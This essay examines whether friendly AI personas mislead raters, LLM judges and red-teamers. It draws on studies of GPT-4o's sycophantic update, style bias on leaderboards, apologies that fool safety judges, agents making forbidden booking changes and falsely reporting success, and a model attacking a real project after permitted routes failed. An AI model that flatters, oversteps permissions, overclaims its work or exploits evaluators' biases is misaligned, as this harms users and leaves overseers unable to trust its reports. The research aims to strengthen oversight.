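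Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) give further reason to distinguish a model's visible behaviour from its values. They trained models on documents about the models' intended values, then fine-tuned them all on the same examples of good behaviour. The models could still end up with different values, depending on the documents. Two agents that learned from the same polite examples might therefore act differently in a situation those examples did not cover.

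The evidence for character training also has limits. Anthropic's researchers ran these experiments on the company's own models, mainly with artificial dilemmas that may not resemble an agent's ordinary work. They also found that training directly on such dilemmas can improve a model's score without making it much safer elsewhere. In May 2026, Anthropic described these methods as part of Claude's training. Two months later, Mythos 5 attacked a real project. Newer Claude models have done far better in AISI's scenarios, which may be because the training works or because the models recognise tests.

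Marks and colleagues are also unsure how complete their theory is. On one view, the model only simulates the Assistant, so the Assistant's character is all there is to understand. On another, the model has its own aims and plays the Assistant when doing so serves them. Even a perfectly consistent persona would then be little evidence of what the model would do when those aims were at stake. Anthropic has described shaping its models' characteristics as "more of an art than a science".

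Even a real improvement in character may not make an agent less risky. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic called an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, its "best-aligned" so far but also said it probably posed the greatest risk of this kind. Anthropic compared it to a skilled mountain guide, whom climbers hire to reach more dangerous places. A better agent may make fewer bad choices but do more damage with each one, because it is more capable and people give it more access.

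### What an agent's manner can indicate

Users can't choose between agents by friendliness if all of them are friendly, and developers of commercial agents have good reason to make them so. A change in one agent's manner during a task may be more informative. Marks and colleagues mention that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing a Pokémon game, and that it seemed to reason and make decisions less well when it did. If a coding agent that is normally calm becomes frantic after several failed attempts, its user has some reason to pause it and look at what it has been doing. An agent can also make bad decisions while calm, so a calm manner doesn't show that the task is going well.

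A direct question can reveal what an agent understands. Mythos 5 answered that an attack would hurt a real person, which showed that it could recognise the harm, so more facts about the victim were unlikely to change its behaviour. The explicit ban was more effective. Similarly, the programmer with the old project would do better to tell the agent which folders it must not touch than to ask whether it understands why they matter. Blocking access to those folders would be better still.

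An agent's record of deferential behaviour is better evidence of what it will do than deferential wording. An agent that has asked before every deletion for months will probably ask before the next ordinary one. That record is weaker evidence of what the agent will do when the permitted route fails and it has started looking for another. Mythos 5 turned to the outside project in that situation. To find out how an agent behaves then, someone has to block the permitted route in a safe test environment where the agent has the same tools it will have in use.

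## Whether agreeable models mislead evaluators and red-teamers

An agent's manner may affect how evaluators judge its test results. Developers rely on three kinds of evaluator. Users and paid raters say which answers they prefer. LLM judges, which are language models that score other models' outputs, do similar work faster and more cheaply. Red-teamers are people who probe a system for harmful behaviour before or after its release.

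A pleasant manner could mislead evaluators and red-teamers in different ways. Raters can reasonably prefer a pleasant answer, but a developer can mistake that preference for evidence that the model is sound. An LLM judge may have learned that safe answers often contain an apology, and so give too much credit to answers that apologize. A red-teamer might come to like a model, or accept its explanations, and stop testing it too soon.

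### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, much more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI had trained the update partly by scoring the model's answers with several reward signals and making high-scoring answers more likely. One new signal came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked useful by itself, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

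The new version generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", and some worried about its tone and style, but they did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for it. OpenAI had to weigh good results against a few testers' impressions, and it released the update because users had responded well. It later described this decision as "the wrong call".

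OpenAI completed the release on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday it could see something was wrong and changed the model's instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. In a shorter post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company says it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Users in the trial probably did like the answers, but the trial doesn't show that flattery made them think the model was safer. OpenAI was wrong to treat their approval as a reason to discount its testers' doubts. Those testers had spent a lot of time with the model, and its manner made them suspicious. Someone who knows how the previous version behaved can treat a change of tone as a warning.

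OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and let some users try models earlier. It also committed to blocking a release over problems in areas such as deception or personality, even when user trials look good. It announced these changes within days of the rollback, too early to know how well they would work.

### Taking style out of a leaderboard

Preference ratings also decide how models rank on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. A statistical model called Bradley–Terry turns the votes into a strength, β, for each AI model. The probability that model A beats model B is

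P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B)).

Two equally strong models each win half the time. But a model can gain strength in this calculation by writing attractively, whether or not its answers are correct. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the group behind the leaderboard added a term for style:

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B + γz)).

Here z is the difference in style between the two answers, and γ is how strongly voters respond to it. For length, z is the difference between the two lengths divided by their sum, then rescaled, so a gap of 20 words counts for much more between two short answers than between two long ones. Fitting the formula to all the votes estimates each model's strength with style held constant.

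LMSYS estimated γ for length at 0.249. Between two equally strong models, one extra unit of z would raise the longer answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 56%. Lists, headings and bold type had much smaller effects, with coefficients between 0.019 and 0.031. Adjusting for all four features moved GPT-4o mini from 6th place to 11th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) extended the method to emojis and emotional tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones about 64% of the time. The adjusted coefficients for tone were small (0.029 for very positive and −0.026 for neutral, compared with 0.238 for length), so most of that advantage seems to come from other differences between the answers. Emojis made almost no difference. Even so, adjusting for style and tone lowered the rank of some expressive models, such as Grok-3,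 and raised that of the more subdued Claude 3.7.

These adjustments can remove too much or too little. A longer answer may win because it explains more, and adjusting for length would then hide a real strength. A cheerful model may also be better or worse in ways the formula doesn't include. Even a perfect adjustment would show only which answers people prefer, since nobody asked the voters how risky a model seemed.

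### Apologies and LLM judges

A more direct method is to change only the wording of an answer and see whether the verdict on its safety changes. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) did this in *Safer or Luckier?* with 11 LLM judges from five model families. They used 2,303 pairs of answers to prompts about misinformation, self-harm, toxicity, sexually explicit content and child sexual abuse. The judges picked the safer answer in each pair or called a tie.

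The researchers added apologies such as "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this" to the start of some answers. In their example, the rest of the answer, a list of tweets promoting the chemtrail conspiracy theory, is unchanged.

In one test, the judges compared each answer with a copy of itself that began with the apology, so the right verdict was always a tie. The researchers subtracted the percentage of verdicts for the original from the percentage for the apologetic copy. A score of 0 means no bias, and 100 means the judge always chose the apologetic copy. In a more realistic test, the two answers came from different models. The researchers added the apology to all of one model's answers and measured how much its win rate changed. The table gives the results for seven of the judges.

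| Judge | Net preference for the apologetic copy | Change in win rate between models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97 | +15 points |
| GPT-4o | 83 | +13 points |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67 | +10 points |
| Llama 3 70B | 66 | +6 points |
| Mistral Large | 39 | +1 point |
| Command R Plus | −2 | +1 point |
| Command R | −49 | −8 points |

The paper's abstract gives the maximum effect as 98%, though the detailed results give 97%. Both figures apply only to nearly identical answers, where a judge has little except the apology to distinguish them. In the realistic test, the largest change was 15 points, which is still enough to reverse the ranking of two similar models.

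The added sentence expressed regret and also said that the chatbot would not answer. A judge may have believed this without noticing that the answer followed. A friendly closing line offering further help changed win rates by at most 2 points. The experiment therefore shows that the wording of a refusal can mislead LLM judges, but it provides little evidence that warmth in general does.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also tried juries, in which several judges vote. The best jury combined three models chosen partly for their opposing biases. It was much less sensitive to wording than most single judges, but the apology still affected it. Voting can cancel a bias only when the jurors don't share it, and most of these judges favoured the apology.

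Checking a judge against human verdicts may not reveal that it is sensitive to wording. If most of the safe answers in a test set contain an apology, a judge that only checks for apologies will agree with people most of the time. In this study, the judges that agreed with people more often were not consistently less sensitive to wording.

All 11 judges are now old, and newer ones may handle a misplaced apology better. But in June 2026, Alloula, Licini and colleagues reported a related weakness in 13 models in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*. The judges could learn from new information, but they rarely changed a verdict when the context or the definition of safety conflicted with the judgments they already tended to make. Telling a judge to ignore tone may therefore not be enough. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) treats answers that open with safety language and then comply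 as a type that simple rules classify badly, and uses judges from two model families to reduce shared errors.

### Judging what an agent did

A judge evaluating an agent has to assess its actions as well as its words. For *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran 2,160 simulated customer-service conversations in which agents could change airline bookings and shop orders. In one, a customer asks to cancel a reservation that the airline's policy does not allow the agent to cancel. The agent cancels it anyway, the conversation ends politely, and the LLM judge passes it.

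Two people labelled 120 of the conversations without seeing any automatic verdicts. They found 11 in which the agent had made a forbidden change and 55 in which it had done everything correctly. Im then gave the full records, including the agent's actions, to three OpenAI models acting as judges.

| Judge | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Correct conversations failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
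| GPT-4.1 mini with the policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with the policy | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0 | 40 |

The policy document made almost no difference to the weaker judges. It made the strongest judge so strict that it caught every forbidden change but also marked most of the correct conversations as failures.

Im notes that the conversations could end politely but did not vary their politeness, so something else may have misled the judges. A judge without the policy could hardly know that a cancellation was forbidden. The weaker judges still approved forbidden changes when they had the policy, perhaps because they applied it badly.

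Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, uses "false success" to mean an agent's claim to have finished a task that it has not finished, such as telling a customer about a refund that was never paid. Among 9,876 conversations from the same benchmark, 1,730 were failures, and about 36% of those were false successes. Three LLM judges rated task completion 0.27 to 0.36 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the agent confidently claimed success than when it admitted failure. The pattern held even among conversations where the agent had failed.

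A judge is right to treat an admission of failure as evidence of failure, but wrong to accept a claim of success without checking it. In a preliminary test, Advani rewrote honest admissions as confident claims of completion, and the judges changed their verdicts in roughly 20–25% of cases. This is only indirect evidence about a friendly persona, because the rewriting changed what the agent claimed as well as its tone, and confidence isn't the same as warmth.

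Confident wording made it harder for judges to tell false successes from real ones, but they were bad at it even when the wording was removed. Advani measured their accuracy on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 0.576 with the whole conversation, 0.640 without the agent's last message and 0.605 with everything the agent had said removed. In a second benchmark, where agents reported success through a database entry instead of a message, no judge scored above 0.54 at telling false reports of success from honest reports of failure.

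Judges do better when they have the right evidence and clear instructions. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) took correct runs from a simulated support desk and inserted one fault into each copy, such as a refund issued without the required eligibility check. One judge saw only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. On four types of fault that left the reply unchanged, it flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs, but it flagged the matching correct runs just as often because the text it read was identical.

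The same model did far better when it saw every step and was told to check each one, flagging all 200 of those faults and none of the 100 correct runs. But it hardly checked the reply itself. When Mohammadi added one of four invented promises to the reply, the judge caught one of the promises every time but the other three only once in 42 cases. So a judge can check an agent's actions well and still miss a false assurance to the customer.

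An agent's report is a poor substitute for the record of what it did. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, between 59% and 96% of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a full review or did not mention the unread files.

### Do red-teamers go easy on friendly models?

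No published study seems to have tested whether a model's friendliness, likeability or rapport with red-teamers changes what they find.

Most research on red-teamers doesn't examine whether agreeable models mislead them. *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023) is an interview study of people who try to get language models past their limits. Participants most often described the model as a kind of fortress to break into, and next most often as an object to push around. One participant liked the phrase "trying to provoke language models" but noticed that it made the model sound human. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) examines how the work affects red-teamers' mental health and points out that they know they are talking to a machine.

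Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods. They found thirteen ways the instructions vary, including the risk named, the time allowed and the reward offered. The model's manner is not among them, so organisers apparently don't routinely tell red-teamers to allow for it.

Red-teamers are probably less easily swayed by a friendly persona than ordinary users. They are trying to make the system fail, and some can win prize money for doing so. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) argues that the work requires an "antagonistic imagination". Success is also often easy to recognise. A red-teamer trying to get a model to produce a forbidden text can see whether it appears, however nicely the model behaves. Expertise may help too, as it seems to have done for OpenAI's testers and for the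 knowledgeable investors who saw more risk in a human-like financial adviser.

But this protection may be weaker when red-teamers test agents. They often have to decide whether an agent lost track of an instruction or disregarded it, and the agent's fluent explanation may be the easiest evidence to find. Like the people who played against the robot Echo, a red-teamer may be more forgiving of a harmful act that the agent describes as a slip, and report it as a minor bug instead of a serious problem. Some exercises last two weeks, which could add to this because people can become attached to machines they use for long periods.

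An adversarial purpose also helps red-teamers find only the problems they are looking for. Feffer and colleagues simulated 22,500 attacks, changing only the instructions to an AI attacker. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples of harm and less often when they defined the harm explicitly. This doesn't show how human red-teamers would respond, but it suggests that an exercise's findings depend partly on what its organisers ask for. If nobody asks red-teamers to look for flattery or misleading reports, a pleasant model may pass even if its manner misled no one.

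An agent's manner probably has little effect on red-teamers when a failure is unmistakable, and more when they have to interpret what the agent did. Researchers could test this by giving one group a warm version of an agent and another group a plain version, with the same faults planted in both. They could compare how many faults each group found, how serious it judged them and how soon it stopped looking.

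### Making tests depend less on manner

Scoring what an agent did is the most reliable way to keep its manner from affecting its score. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes this method in τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark from which Im's and Advani's test set developed. A program compares the final state of the database with the correct one, so the agent's tone cannot affect the result. In Im's study, this kind of scoring caught all 11 forbidden changes. A much simpler check, based only on whether a task called for a change and whether the agent had made one, also caught all 11.

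But someone has to specify the correct result in advance, which is much harder for open-ended work than for a benchmark. The simpler check needs less preparation but misses more. People thought the agent had wrongly handled the decision to change data in 53 of the 120 conversations, and the check missed 29 of these. In most of those 29, the agent had made an expected change but got its content or timing wrong.

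The final state also doesn't show how the agent reached it. If an agent unnecessarily reads a customer's private messages, for example, the database doesn't change. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) uses the term "corrupt success" for runs that reach the right result by breaking the rules. According to Advani, the paper found violations in 27–78% of the successes reported on τ-bench. Evaluators therefore need to examine the record of actions as well as the result.

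Hiding the agent's messages from a judge, or rewriting them in a neutral style, is easy, but Advani's results suggest that it improves accuracy only slightly. It can also hide real failures, such as telling a customer that a refund is on its way when it isn't. A neutral rewrite might drop a warning or make a hedged statement sound certain. It would be safer to judge the actions without the messages, then check each factual claim in the messages against the actions. For single answers, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant similarly suggest asking a judge, for example, whether an answer contains misinformation, instead of asking which of two answers is safer.

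Developers also need to test agents with tools and realistic obstacles, because conversation alone can miss serious faults. Standard tests largely missed the harm done by warmth training, and Mythos 5 attacked a real project only after permitted methods had failed. But realistic tests are expensive to build, and models may recognise them as tests. The tests also produce long records that people find hard to judge. Im's two labellers at first agreed in only 65% of conversations on whether the agent had followed the policy, and in 74% after they settled on a clearer criterion.

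None of these practices measures how much an agent's manner affects its evaluators, which requires comparing personas on the same tasks. Researchers could take records of correct and faulty runs and rewrite only the agent's messages, giving each run a warm and a plain version with identical actions and facts. As in the proposed experiment on permissions, counting both the correct and the faulty runs that evaluators pass would distinguish general leniency from a poorer ability to tell correct runs from faulty ones.

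That comparison keeps the agent's conduct fixed, so it can't show whether a warm persona makes the agent itself behave worse. To test that, researchers would have to let the warm and plain versions carry out the tasks freely and score their actions. They would also need to create the persona the way the developer does, because training a model to be warm did more damage than instructing it to be warm. Rare failures would still be hard to compare. If an agent does serious harm in one run out of 1,000, researchers need about 3,000 runs of each version to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.
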